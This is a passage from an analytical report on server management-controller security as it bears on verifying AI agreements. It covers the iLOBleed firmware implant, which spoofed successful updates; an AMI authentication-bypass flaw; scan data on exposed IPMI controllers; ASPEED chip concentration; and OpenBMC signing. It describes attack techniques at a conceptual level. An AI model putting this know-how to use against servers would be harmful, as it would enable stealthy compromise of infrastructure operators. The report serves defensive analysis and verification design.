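The iLOBleed implant avoided removal mainly by faking firmware updates. When an administrator uploaded new firmware, the implant blocked the installation but produced the messages and log entries of a successful one and displayed the new version number in the web console. An administrator who followed the standard advice to keep firmware current would have seen nothing wrong while the old, infected firmware kept running.

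The attackers made one visible mistake by not copying HPE's redesign of the iLO web pages. A screenshot that Eclypsium reproduces from Amnpardaz shows an infected controller that is labeled as version 2.55 but has the login page of version 2.30. Anyone who knew the newer page could spot the difference, but the attackers could easily correct it in a later version of the implant.

Amnpardaz later released an open-source scanner. *HP iLO Security*, from the company's antivirus brand Padvish, says the tool copies the firmware off the controller and checks it against a list of genuine versions. This is a much better test than looking at a login page, but it depends on getting an accurate copy, which could be difficult if the infected controller supplies it.

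#### Why wipe the disks?

When Amnpardaz found the implant, the attackers had set it to wipe the server's disks at intervals. Amnpardaz guessed that they wanted to destroy the system again after an administrator reinstalled it.

Amnpardaz thought the tool's cost pointed to an advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a skilled and well-funded group that often works for a state. Destroying data was an odd use for such an expensive tool because it draws attention, and Amnpardaz called it "a blatant mistake" by the attackers. Amnpardaz also believed the attackers were hiding their tracks, so they may have finished spying and destroyed the data to remove the evidence.

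Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* points out that the United States and Israel are suspected of other sophisticated cyberattacks on Iran. That suggests both might have had a motive, but it doesn't connect either to this implant.

#### Did the victims lack a patch?

HPE said the attackers had exploited CVE-2017-12542, a flaw it had disclosed and patched in 2017. Périgaud and colleagues used this web server flaw in their iLO 4 research, and Moore calls it the most exploited iLO bug. HPE told The Hacker News (*HP Rootkit Data Wiping Attacks*, 2021) that customers who had followed its advice or moved to iLO 5 were not susceptible. HPE's January 2022 customer notice, which BugZero (2022) reproduces, also lists iLO 2 and iLO 3 as unaffected.

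If HPE is right, the victims had left a fix uninstalled for about three years. Amnpardaz disagreed. In an HPE forum thread, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a poster from Amnpardaz wrote that the company had seen these attacks affect fully patched servers, from the seventh generation (G7) to the tenth (G10), but had found the persistent implant only in iLO 4.

According to the poster, an attacker can install an older version of the firmware, use the flaw in that version to infect the controller, and then reinstall the newer version. Gen10 servers, which have iLO 5, can block older versions, but administrators have to turn this setting on. Amnpardaz knew of no equivalent setting on earlier servers.

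Eclypsium likewise warned that iLO 5 systems could be affected if they accept downgrades, even though they have a hardware root of trust. This is compatible with a narrow reading of HPE's statement, because HPE was describing a flaw in iLO 4, while Eclypsium was describing what an attacker might do to an iLO 5 controller after installing older firmware with its own flaws. Nobody has published an example of iLOBleed on iLO 5. The forum post doesn't say what happened to the Gen10 servers and includes no evidence, so it is more a reason for caution than proof of an infection.

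It is also unclear how the attackers first reached the controllers. They may have come in over the management network, or taken over the host first and attacked the controller from there. The missing patch is a plausible explanation for at least some infections, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it explains all of them.

Many other servers lacked the patch. After Amnpardaz's report, volunteers from the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure scanned the internet and found 8,315 addresses with vulnerable iLO systems on 1 January 2022. Janssen (2022), in *Report DIVD-2021-00039*, writes that the volunteers notified the owners and found only 281 vulnerable addresses on 15 February, a fall of 97%. Some owners may have taken their controllers offline instead of patching them. If the scan relied on version numbers, it could also have counted infected controllers as patched.

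### CVE-2024-54085

The AMI flaw that CISA listed in 2025 is almost the opposite of iLOBleed. Its technical details are public, but the attacks are not.

AMI's MegaRAC firmware has an internal network link that lets the host send Redfish commands to the BMC, sometimes without logging in. The BMC decided whether a request had come over this link partly by reading an address in the request itself, so an outsider could pose as the host by supplying the right address. Vlad Babkin, who discovered the flaw at Eclypsium, called it "one of the easiest bugs you can probably exploit" on the company's podcast (*BTS #54*, 2025).

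The outsider could then create an administrator account. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, the original disclosure from March 2025, lists what might follow, including ransomware, altered firmware, endless restarts, and physical damage from excessive voltage. Eclypsium confirmed only the creation of the account in that disclosure. The account didn't provide full control of the BMC's Linux system, but Babkin said an attacker could gain it by also exploiting one of the flaws that NVIDIA's team had found in the same firmware.

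AMI had already fixed a very similar login bypass in 2023. Eclypsium said the earlier patch closed the original hole, but could not determine whether the new one came from an incomplete fix or a change elsewhere in the code. Supermicro similarly fixed its signature check repeatedly.

#### Which servers were affected?

Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on the HPE Cray XD670 and an Asus server, and found it in the code of an ASRock Rack device. The XD670 is an AI server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. It runs AMI's firmware instead of HPE's own iLO, so a buyer who had read only about iLO security would have missed the problem.

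SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* adds Lenovo to the confirmed makers, and The Stack also names Gigabyte, NetApp, Siemens and Blackcore. The flaw didn't affect every product from these companies. NetApp (2025) lists the controllers in four of its StorageGRID models as affected and those in four others as unaffected because they run different firmware versions.

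AMI released its patch in March 2025, and each server maker then had to pass it on. Makers number their versions differently, so an operator with several brands of server can't look for one safe version number. Babkin said the only precise test for the flaw was to try the exploit. His colleague Wes Dobry said some servers were already too old to receive an update.

#### What is known about the exploitation?

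On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities "based on evidence of active exploitation". US federal agencies had until 16 July to deal with the flaw, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* treats the listing as CISA's first public acknowledgement that attackers were exploiting BMCs.

CISA did not say who the attackers were, how many organisations they had attacked or what they did after getting in. SecurityWeek found no public reports describing an attack. GCVE's copy of the record lists ransomware use as "unknown". It also gives 80% confidence in successful exploitation, but that figure is based on CISA's own catalogue, so it adds no independent evidence.

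The listing is still substantial evidence of exploitation. Paul Asadoorian, who hosts Eclypsium's podcast, recalled a former CISA employee saying that the agency checks outside reports of exploitation before listing a flaw. Eclypsium knew of no exploitation in March, so attackers may have started using the flaw after its publication, but they could also have found it earlier without anyone noticing.

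Eclypsium had no evidence pointing to a particular group or country. Asadoorian said he had asked a language model who might be responsible, and the output listed mostly Chinese groups that target network equipment. This was a guess based on the type of target and shouldn't count as attribution.

Babkin offered two explanations for why CISA took so long to list its first BMC flaw. One is that outsiders have trouble reaching BMCs, because organisations with many servers usually keep the BMCs on a separate network. The other is that attackers had been exploiting BMCs for years and nobody had found out until then. Both may be true. Moore's timeline gives the second some support, since it includes attacks on iLO and through IPMI in 2017 and 2018, well before the CISA listing.

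### The dispute over Supermicro

The most famous alleged attack on server hardware is also the hardest to assess. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to Supermicro motherboards. According to the report, the chips were connected to the BMC and could use it to alter the server's software and contact the attackers' computers. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed people and wrote that almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon.

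Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the story in unusual detail. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in any server, and Amazon said the same of its Supermicro boards. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. In December 2018, Supermicro announced that an outside investigations firm had tested a sample of its boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware.

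Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second article in February 2021, based on interviews with more than 50 people. It made several broader claims:

- In 2010, the US Defense Department found servers sending information about its networks to China because of malicious code in their start-up firmware.
- In 2014, Intel traced an intrusion to an update downloaded from Supermicro's website.
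- The FBI later warned some companies about added chips on Supermicro boards.

Supermicro called the article a collection of inaccurate allegations and said that no US agency had ever contacted it about the supposed investigations.

There are reasons to take Bloomberg's account seriously. It had many sources, a few of whom agreed to be named in 2021, and the attack it described is technically possible. In December 2018, the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed that a small device on the connection between a Supermicro BMC and its flash chip could change the firmware as the BMC read it.

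The evidence against the 2018 story is stronger. Nobody has publicly produced a tampered board, a photograph of a chip recovered from one, or a copy of its code. Apple and Amazon could have faced serious legal trouble for lying to investors about something this specific, and an independent laboratory that found such a chip would have had strong reasons to publish. Apple also suggested that the story might stem from confusion over a 2016 incident, in which it found an infected driver on a single Supermicro server in one of its laboratories. People who heard about this second-hand might have exaggerated it.

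The 2021 claims are harder to judge because several concern secret government investigations. A compromised update is also a more ordinary kind of attack than an added chip. But these claims, too, lack published technical evidence. Binarly found flaws in Supermicro's signature checks that could have let someone install altered firmware, but the flaws don't show whether anyone did.

Bloomberg's articles, even if entirely right, would show only that Chinese intelligence infiltrated Supermicro's suppliers and products. Bloomberg didn't accuse the company's management of attacking its customers.

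### State implants in server firmware

There is better evidence that the NSA has put implants in servers, though not in their BMCs. In December 2013, the German magazine Der Spiegel published pages from an internal NSA catalogue of surveillance tools. One tool, DEITYBOUNCE, hid in the host firmware of several Dell PowerEdge models and ran while the operating system loaded. Another, IRONCHEF, used the host firmware of an HP ProLiant server together with a hidden radio device. Most experts accept the catalogue as genuine, although the NSA hasn't confirmed it.

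A separate NSA document, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed implants and sent the packages on to the customers. This method doesn't require the maker's help. After the catalogue appeared, Dell said it did not work with any government to make its products vulnerable.

The catalogue dates from around 2008, and secure boot would make the same methods harder today. Still, the catalogue shows that at least one state considered server firmware worth attacking when servers ran far less valuable work. A BMC would give such an attacker clear advantages over host firmware, including its own network connection and the ability to run while the host is off. No leaked document or official statement of comparable quality shows a state using a BMC implant, though a state may have been behind iLOBleed.

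### How many controllers are exposed?

Few attacks are known, even though many BMCs are exposed to the internet. For his 2026 research, Moore used a search engine for internet-connected equipment to list likely management devices, then probed them. On the public internet, 126,151 hosts responded. Of these, 83,659 were BMCs and 27,796 were decoys, which security researchers and others run to attract attackers. Most of the rest were serial console servers, power equipment or devices the scanner could not classify.

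Moore also ran the same tests on devices from companies' internal networks.

| Result | Public internet | Internal networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices that responded | 126,151 | 130,448 |
| Responded to IPMI | 40,634 | 72,996 |
| Disclosed a password hash | 24,129 (59%) | 61,817 (85%) |
| Accepted a login with no username | 7,614 (19%) | 3,239 (4%) |
| Opened a session with no password check | 697 (2%) | 1,576 (2%) |

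The percentages are shares of the devices that responded to IPMI. NVIDIA's team used this type of hash to guess passwords offline in its attack on AMI's firmware. An attacker who obtains the hash may still fail to break in, because a long random password could take too long to guess. The IPMI standard requires the disclosure, so operators can't fix it with a patch. They can only disable IPMI, restrict who can reach it, or choose better usernames and passwords.

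Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reports a second survey, from July 2026, in which researchers at Lava found more than 36,000 exposed BMCs with a 13-year-old IPMI flaw, presumably the same flaw as in Moore's survey. This is about 50% more than Moore's 24,129, perhaps because the two teams chose their targets differently or because Moore's scanner skipped decoys. The problem has lasted since at least 2013, when a survey cited by Moore found about 100,000 exposed controllers, roughly 40% of them vulnerable.

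The internal results are probably more relevant to AI clusters, whose operators have strong reasons to keep BMCs off the internet. An attacker inside the network could have used previously known flaws to take over 10,776 of the 130,448 internal devices without a password. Moore's new findings raised the number to 38,119, or 29%. The sample comes from corporate inventories, so it doesn't represent all companies, and Moore gives no separate figure for AI servers.

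#### Survivor bias

Moore treats the difference between the two populations as indirect evidence of past attacks. The easiest targets on the internet may have disappeared because someone broke into them and their owners then repaired or disconnected them. If so, the lower rates on the internet partly reflect years of unreported attacks.

This is plausible, but the gap could have other causes. Decoys make up 22% of the internet hosts and none of the internal ones, which lowers any rate Moore calculates over all internet hosts. The two groups may also differ in server brand and age. One of the worst settings, accepting a login with no username, is more common on the internet, where survivor bias should have made it rarer. The scan data therefore can't show how many BMCs attackers have taken over.

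#### What Moore's 123 findings add

Moore's team also confirmed 123 security findings across 31 vendors and rated 23 of them critical or high. The findings include the OpenBMC flaws mentioned earlier, and some concern other management devices, such as Lantronix's console servers and Eaton's power equipment. Most of the 123 require a valid login. The more serious exceptions are four chains of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, that let an outsider with no password become an administrator.

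Researchers found these weaknesses, and attackers may never have used most of them. But they suggest that there are many more usable flaws than CISA's single listing from 2025 implies.

### Has a server maker attacked a customer through a BMC?

There is no well-documented public case of a server maker using a BMC against its own customer. The attackers behind iLOBleed abused HPE's controller, but nothing suggests that HPE was involved. CISA listed CVE-2024-54085 without accusing AMI of wrongdoing. The NSA's catalogue describes tools for attacking Dell and HP servers but gives no sign that the companies took part.

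This is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed. Analysts found iLOBleed after its operators had started destroying disks, and an outdated web page helped reveal it. A maker could avoid both kinds of exposure by putting its code in an official update and damaging nothing. Comparing a server's firmware with the official release wouldn't reveal the code either.

Moore's team unpacked firmware from dozens of vendors, and NVIDIA, Binarly and Eclypsium have closely examined widely used products. They found careless code, shared keys and some features that look like back doors, but they haven't reported evidence that a maker used any of these against a customer. If makers routinely did this to many customers, someone would probably have found it by now, but a rare operation against a few targets would be much easier to miss.

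Such an operation has a precedent in another industry. In 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. Governments around the world paid for its machines, which the two agencies had rigged so that they could read the messages. Some customers grew suspicious, but the full story took about half a century to come out.

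## How much depends on ASPEED, the main chip supplier?

New firmware can fix a BMC's software but not the circuits of its chip. Most server makers buy that chip from ASPEED Technology, which had 70% of the world's BMC market in November 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The share may have grown since. The investment blogger brodoginvestment relays a forecast of 84% for 2026 in *個股報告解析-Aspeed 信驊科技*, but a second-hand forecast is weak evidence.

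### The company and its suppliers

ASPEED was founded in 2004 and is based in Hsinchu, Taiwan. It is fabless, meaning it designs chips and pays other companies to make them. Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) investor relations material*, a summary of the company's slides, puts its staff at 120 in October 2026. ASPEED bought a competing line of server management chips from Broadcom in 2016, according to IMPO's *Aspeed Technology Inc*.

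ASPEED's revenue grew 41% in 2025, to NT$9.1 billion, according to Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026 it reached NT$13.8 billion (about US$430 million), 88% more than in the same months of 2025. These totals include sales of some video and camera products.

ASPEED supplies BMCs for servers with NVIDIA chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and AI servers account for part of its growth. They brought in about 15% of ASPEED's revenue in 2024, and its chairman, Chris Lin, expected 20–25% in 2025. ASPEED's slides give a maximum of 81 BMCs for an NVL72 AI rack, according to Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) Investor presentation summary*. The earlier count of 71 per rack also comes to 81 if we assume two BlueField-3 cards per compute tray and exclude the power shelves. Demand for conventional servers has also risen. In Washinmura's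 *ASPEED* (2026), a translated news report, Lin attributes this demand to AI agents and calls it stronger than expected.

Other companies package and test the chips after manufacture. DIGITIMES's *BMC需求勁揚 信驊卡位封測產能、提前備料* (2026), a December report on ASPEED's efforts to reserve capacity for this work, lists the Taiwanese packaging and testing companies ASE and Sigurd among its keywords. A disruption in Taiwan could therefore affect these suppliers as well as ASPEED.

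### Three generations of chip

ASPEED's recent chips differ most in what happens in the first moments after power arrives.

| | AST2500 | AST2600 | AST2700 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First code to run | Whatever is in the flash chip | Unchangeable code in the BMC chip | Unchangeable code in the BMC chip |
| Permanent memory for start-up keys | None | Yes | Yes |
| Secure boot in hardware | No | Yes, if the server maker turns it on | Yes, with an open-source security block |

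On an AST2500, anyone who can rewrite the flash chip controls the BMC from its first instruction, unless the server maker has added its own protection.

The AST2600 has one-time-programmable memory, made of fuses that nobody can reset. According to *Secure Boot & Image Signing*, an unofficial tutorial for developers, the server maker generates its own signing key and burns a fingerprint of the public half into these fuses. The chip's built-in code uses that fingerprint to check the first part of the bootloader at every start, and halts if the signature doesn't match. The tutorial gives the usual number of key slots as four. A maker can retire a key and move to an empty slot, but can't add another key once all the slots are used.

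ASPEED writes the chip's built-in code and the server maker chooses the signing key, so ASPEED can't sign firmware for another company's board. But ASPEED's code checks whether each signature is valid. If that code had a flaw or a hidden exception, no update could remove it from chips already in use.

The AST2600 matters most for servers already in operation. In November 2024, 魏, a reporter for the Taiwanese financial site Anue, wrote that Lin expected the chip to provide 80–85% of ASPEED's revenue in 2025. Lin expected large sales of the AST2700 to begin in 2026 or 2027.

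The AST2700 adds Caliptra, a small security block with its own processor and unchangeable code. ASPEED's *Server Management* says Caliptra protects the integrity and confidentiality of the chip's critical operations. Caliptra's circuit design is open source, so outsiders can study it. The security company NCC Group examined an early version for Microsoft in 2023 (*Public Report*, 2023).

Caliptra makes the AST2700's root of trust easier to inspect, but not the rest of the chip, including the parts that connect to the host. Chip designers can integrate Caliptra in two ways, according to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*. In newer designs it controls the start-up sequence, while in older ones the chip's own built-in code still does, and everyone has to trust that code as before. An inspector would need to know which method ASPEED used.

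### Shortage or embargo

Supply was already tight in 2026. In June, Lin said that manufacturing capacity limited ASPEED more than orders did, and that customers were rushing to secure chips (Chen, 2026, *Aspeed sees 2027 demand surge as agentic AI tightens supply chain capacity*). By September the bottlenecks were easing, but orders for 2027 exceeded the revenue ASPEED expected for all of 2026 (Han, 2026, *AI demand gives Aspeed visibility into 2027 as supply constraints ease*). In October, DIGITIMES's *News tagged Aspeed* still described supply as the limit on growth.

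A server maker has to redesign the board and adapt the firmware to use another company's chip, so a shortage of this fairly cheap part can delay a very expensive server.

An embargo is harder to predict. Chinese customers brought orders forward in late 2024, according to 魏's report, perhaps as a precaution against trade restrictions. A blockade of Taiwan would probably cut off most BMC chips, but it would also cut off NVIDIA's GPUs, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. Dependence on ASPEED therefore adds little to that risk. It would matter more if a government blocked BMC sales to one country that could still get processors elsewhere.

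Everyone would quickly notice a shortage of ASPEED's chips, and it would not give anyone access to servers already running. But it could obstruct an AI agreement if the parties decided to replace the controllers in existing servers, because they would be competing for chips with customers who had ordered more than a year ahead.

### One design error in many servers

A design error in an ASPEED chip can affect competing server brands at once, as Pantsdown did. More such errors are likely, since complex chips usually have some. Outsiders have a reasonable chance of finding them because they can buy a server with the same chip and test it. But they may find an error only after a government or criminal group has been exploiting it for years.

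The damage an error does depends on where it is. Server makers could protect their customers from Pantsdown through firmware, and some did so sooner than others. An error in the unchangeable start-up code would be worse. In 2019, a researcher disclosed such a flaw, checkm8, in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple could fix it only in new hardware.

ASPEED also sells chips that manage whole racks, control individual parts of a server and protect firmware. If a server maker buys both its BMC and the chip that checks the BMC's firmware from ASPEED, one error might affect both, depending on how much of their design the two chips share.

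### A deliberate change

Somebody could also deliberately weaken the chip. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to an ASPEED product. It would be harder than planting code in one server maker's firmware, and discovery could ruin the company responsible. But an intelligence service would have an unusually large amount to gain, because one successful change could reach most of the world's new servers. The chance of this happening is probably low, though no one has good data for estimating it.

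An engineer at ASPEED could add a hidden command or an exception to the signature check. The company has only about 120 employees, so a government would have fewer people to recruit than at a large chipmaker, but a security service would also have fewer to vet. Such a change would be hard to recognise even with the complete design files, because it could look like an ordinary debugging feature. One of the Pantsdown bridges is a debugging port, and no one can tell from the circuit why a designer left it on.

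Inspectors can detect a change made at the factory more easily if the designer is honest, because they can compare the finished chip with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this approach in 2023 on four chips with different feature sizes. One team altered the design files in 40 places, and another compared the files with electron microscope images of the chips. The second team found 37 of the differences and missed three, all in the chip with the smallest features (28 nanometres). ASPEED's AST2700 uses a 12-nanometre process, so it would probably be harder to check.

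This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can only test a sample. If the factory changed the circuit in every chip, inspecting one is enough to detect the change. But someone who swapped chips during packaging or shipping might replace only a few. If one chip in 100 had been swapped, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300). If one in 1,000 had been swapped, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips for the same chance, which is more than the 2,502 host BMCs in the 10,000-GPU cluster described earlier.

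ASPEED's new AST1840, a controller for individual parts of a server, includes programmable logic, whose function a customer can change after manufacture. This makes inspection even harder, because images of the silicon wouldn't show what somebody had later loaded into it.

### Alternatives to ASPEED

If ASPEED's share is still about 70%, all the alternatives together have roughly 30%.

| Chip designer | Known or likely use | What it changes for a distrustful buyer |
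| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuvoton (Taiwan) | Microsoft; probably Dell's iDRAC 10 | A different design, but from the same place |
| HPE (US) | HPE's own ProLiant servers | The server maker also controls the chip |
| HiSilicon (China) | Huawei's servers | A chip supplier in the same group as the server maker |
| Loongson (China) | Servers with Loongson processors | A second Chinese source |
| Axiado (US) | A newer entrant | Management and security functions in one chip |

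Nuvoton is the most practical replacement for makers that buy their BMC chips. The company expects its BMC sales to grow faster in 2027 than in 2026, with cloud companies among the new customers (Liu, 2026, *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join*). It has also worked with Microsoft on a BMC called Hydra, according to Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*. Moore got most of Dell's iDRAC 10 firmware running on a software model of a Nuvoton board, which suggests that Dell uses a Nuvoton chip.

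HPE's iLO chip avoids dependence on ASPEED, but other makers don't use it, and HPE's own XD670 AI server doesn't run iLO either.

Chinese chips would help a Chinese operator that fears foreign sabotage or an embargo. They would be less reassuring to a foreign verifier, because the chip designer, server maker and operator could all be under the same government's authority. There is also little published research on the chips' hardware.

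Axiado combines the BMC with a root of trust and other security functions (Byrne, *Axiado Rethinks Server Security, Control*). This removes some parts from the board, but it means trusting one supplier for both the controller and the circuits that check it.

The alternatives may also become more alike. Antmicro's *Caliptra* lists ASPEED, Nuvoton and Axiado as project participants. If all three build the same security block into their chips, inspectors can reuse most of their work on it, but an error in the block could affect all three suppliers.

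### Can an operator replace the controller?

On most server boards, the BMC is soldered in place. The Open Compute Project's Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) standard puts it on a removable card instead. ServeTheHome's *This is the ASPEED AST2700 Next-Gen BMC* shows one such card, made by Pegatron, with an AST2700 and its flash chips. ServeTheHome also shows an older card with an AST2600.

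A removable card would let an operator replace a BMC without discarding the motherboard. The flash chips are on the card, so replacing it would also remove any implant stored in them. In a monitoring agreement, the parties could buy cards in bulk, examine a random sample in a laboratory and install the rest together. Inspectors could later take a few cards for testing without removing entire servers.

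The new card would have the same powers over the host, because it needs them to do its job, and it would still need firmware adapted to that particular motherboard. If the server maker supplies and signs that firmware, it will still hold the signing key after the card is changed.

Replacing removable cards would also leave most of an AI rack's controllers in place. Even if every compute tray in an NVL72 rack had such a card, replacing all the cards would change only 18 of the 71 controllers counted earlier.

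An operator that wanted to cheat could also swap an approved card for one of its own. Soldering makes this harder but not impossible, so the parties would need seals, surprise inspections or some electronic way to identify each card.

### Is concentration good or bad for an agreement?

The case for relying on one supplier is that inspectors would need to do an expensive, thorough inspection only once for each chip version. They could ask ASPEED for its design files and start-up code, compare these with chips bought on the open market, and share test tools across server brands. Because they shared a chip, Moore could run six BMC firmware images from four vendors on a single software model of an AST2600 board, and he found two ways to bypass a login. Inspectors from rival states could repeat such tests independently.

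But anyone who finds a flaw in the common chip, or persuades ASPEED to add one, gains a possible route into most servers. Attackers can share test tools as easily as inspectors can. ASPEED is also subject to Taiwanese law. China might doubt that ASPEED could resist American pressure, while the United States might fear that Chinese intelligence had recruited someone at the company.

Using several suppliers gives operators some protection against sabotage. If an operator divides its servers among three unrelated BMC chips, a flaw in one chip can't directly disable all the servers. The operator has more chips to check, but loses less if a check misses a flaw.

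A verifier benefits less from variety, because an operator that wants to cheat can choose the chip that is easiest to manipulate. If the agreement allows five chips, the verifier has to find the serious weaknesses in all five. A short list of approved chips would suit the verifier better. The list should preferably include designs from at least two companies, so that a shortage or newly discovered flaw doesn't halt every replacement.

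ASPEED's chips would be obvious candidates for such a list because so many servers already use them. But their popularity helps only if ASPEED lets inspectors from both sides see the design. ASPEED already has more orders than it can quickly fill, so it may have little commercial reason to agree unless its largest customers or the Taiwanese government insist.

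## Does open-source firmware remove the vendor's control?

Inspectors would need ASPEED's permission to study its chip designs, but anyone can download the source code of OpenBMC, the open-source firmware that runs on many of those chips. That makes it much easier to check what a BMC is supposed to do. But access to the source code doesn't by itself give the server's owner control, because the owner may have no way to confirm that the server runs the published code or to install a different version.

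### Where OpenBMC comes from and who ships it

OpenBMC is a complete Linux system for a BMC, with programs for sensors, fans, power control, user accounts, IPMI and Redfish. A server maker adds a description of its board and any extra features to the shared code, then builds a firmware image.

Facebook's engineers wrote the first OpenBMC in 2014 for a network switch and published it the next year. IBM was developing similar firmware under the same name for its own servers. In 2018, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took on a shared version, with Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft as founding members. The shared version grew mainly out of IBM's code, and Facebook (now Meta) kept its own version. In a post for AMI, *The $7 Trillion Control Problem*, Philhower (2026) credits the Linux Foundation with originating OpenBMC, which leaves out the earlier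 work at Facebook and IBM.

By early 2025, 72 companies had contributed code to OpenBMC, according to Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* (2025). Eclypsium prepared the paper with AMI and recommends AMI's product in it, so its product comparisons deserve some caution.

| Company | Where it uses OpenBMC | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA | GB200 and GB300 systems, BlueField-3 cards | Its engineers contribute code and have tested it on a GB200 |
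| IBM | Power servers | Its own security bulletins |
| Dell | R670csp | Eclypsium examined the firmware |
| Supermicro | X14DBG-AP | Eclypsium examined the firmware |
| H3C | HDM3 management firmware | Moore's research |
| AMI | MegaRAC OneTree, which it supplies to server makers | AMI's own description |
| Meta, Google, Microsoft | Their own data centre servers | Long involvement in the project; few public details of individual servers |

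Dell and Supermicro use OpenBMC on only some of their models. Dell's mainstream servers run iDRAC, and Moore attributes the firmware on Supermicro's X11 boards to ATEN, a Taiwanese company. A buyer therefore has to check which firmware a particular model runs.

AMI released a Community Edition of OneTree in spring 2026, alongside the commercial version. Philhower argues that the industry needs a common version because dozens of adaptations of OpenBMC now exist. He cites one project maintainer's estimate that a high-end AI rack can run about 60 different builds at once. The estimate probably includes equipment from many suppliers, since NVIDIA lists only a handful of packages for its own GB300 rack. AMI also benefits from making the problem look large. But even if the number were much smaller, a verifier would have to examine each build rather than approve "OpenBMC" once.

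### What an owner needs besides the source code

Open code moves control from the maker to the owner only if four things are true:

1. The published source code produces the image that the server runs.
2. The owner can install an image signed with the owner's own key.
3. The image contains no closed add-ons that the owner can't read or remove.
4. The owner has good reason to trust the BMC chip and its built-in start-up code.

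#### Matching the source to the image

A reproducible build always produces the same bytes from the same source, tools and settings, so programmers use it to show that a firmware image comes from particular source code. Two rival states could each compile the code on their own computers and compare the results with the maker's image. If all three matched, the maker could not have added anything to the image that wasn't in the source.

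Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons, since a compiler may record the time or a folder name, or process files in a different order. Yocto, the system that assembles OpenBMC images, has removed most such differences from its core packages, but each server maker has to do the same for its own additions and publish the exact versions and settings it used. The states would also have to leave the signature out of the comparison, since only the key holder can produce it.

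Britain's experience with Huawei's telecoms equipment shows how hard it can be to confirm that equipment runs the source code its vendor has disclosed. Since 2010, Huawei has funded a centre in England where security-cleared staff examine its source code. In 2018, the centre's oversight board reported that the staff could not reliably show that the code they had reviewed was the code running in British networks, largely because Huawei's build process was so complex.

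A successful match applies only to the image on the maker's website, so someone still has to confirm that a particular BMC is running that image and not an altered one.

#### Closed add-ons

Companies can easily add closed code to OpenBMC because most of the project's own code is under the Apache licence, which lets them change the code and sell the result without publishing their changes. The Linux kernel has a stricter licence, so a company that modifies the kernel has to offer its customers the source for the modified version.

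Eclypsium lists several features that AMI's OneTree has and the shared project lacks, such as a second login factor, encrypted backups and support for certain storage controllers. A customer that wanted to rebuild the same product would need the source code for these too. A verifier could probably accept a closed storage driver, but it would want to read the source code of AMI's add-on for limiting or disabling GPUs.

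#### The chip and its start-up code

Open firmware can also run on a chip with hidden functions. In 2021, Laura Abbott, an engineer at the server maker Oxide, found an undocumented feature in a security chip from NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. Software could use it to alter the chip's supposedly unchangeable start-up code while the chip was running. Oxide had chosen the chip as the root of trust for its servers and was writing open firmware for it. Reading that firmware would not have revealed the feature, because it was part of NXP's hardware. Similarly, reading OpenBMC's code would not reveal any hidden functions in ASPEED's start-up code.

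### Why an owner may be unable to replace open code

The server maker burns its key's fingerprint into the AST2600's one-time-programmable memory and sets another bit there to turn on secure boot. Each bit can change in only one direction, so later software cannot undo either step.

If a server's management controller starts only firmware signed by the maker, the owner can't run its own version, even when the source code is public. The owner can download the code, remove a feature it doesn't trust and build a new image, but the controller won't start that image without the maker's signature, even if it works. The owner can also read the code and publish its flaws, but still needs the maker to fix them.

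Programmers call it tivoization when a device runs open-source software but rejects modified versions. The name comes from the TiVo video recorder, which did this with Linux. In 2007, the Free Software Foundation added a rule against the practice to version 3 of its General Public License. The rule covers consumer products, so it wouldn't help the buyer of a data centre server. The Linux kernel also still uses version 2, which has no such rule.

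A maker can avoid locking the owner out by delivering the chip with its key memory blank for the owner to fill, or by writing the owner's key into a spare slot before delivery. Cloud companies that design their own servers are well placed to arrange this, but a customer buying a few hundred standard machines has much less bargaining power.

The shared OpenBMC code appears to leave secure boot off by default, according to Eclypsium. This is sensible for developers, who could ruin a board by writing the wrong key. With secure boot off, the owner can install any firmware, but so can an intruder who can write to the flash chip. Eclypsium says most production firmware for ASPEED chips turns secure boot on, and warns makers to check that theirs does.

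An operator that signs its own BMC firmware no longer has to worry about the server maker's updates. In an AI agreement, however, this makes the verifier's job harder, because the operator can also sign firmware that reports a false power draw, and the BMC will accept it as genuine. The parties could instead require two signatures on every image, one from the operator and one from the verifier, so that neither could change the firmware alone. This is technically realistic, since Caliptra, the open security block in the AST2700, already supports separate vendor and owner signatures on its own firmware. Extending two-party signing to a whole BMC image would take further work, and someone would have to approve urgent security fixes quickly.

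### Testing an AI server against the list

NVIDIA's GB300 compute tray is a fair test because NVIDIA is an active contributor to OpenBMC and publishes much of its own adapted code.

| Requirement | GB300 compute tray | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source matches the image | NVIDIA publishes code and signed images, but no known independent rebuild matches them | Not shown |
| The owner can sign an image | NVIDIA signs the host BMC and HMC packages, and its update instructions cover only those | Apparently not |
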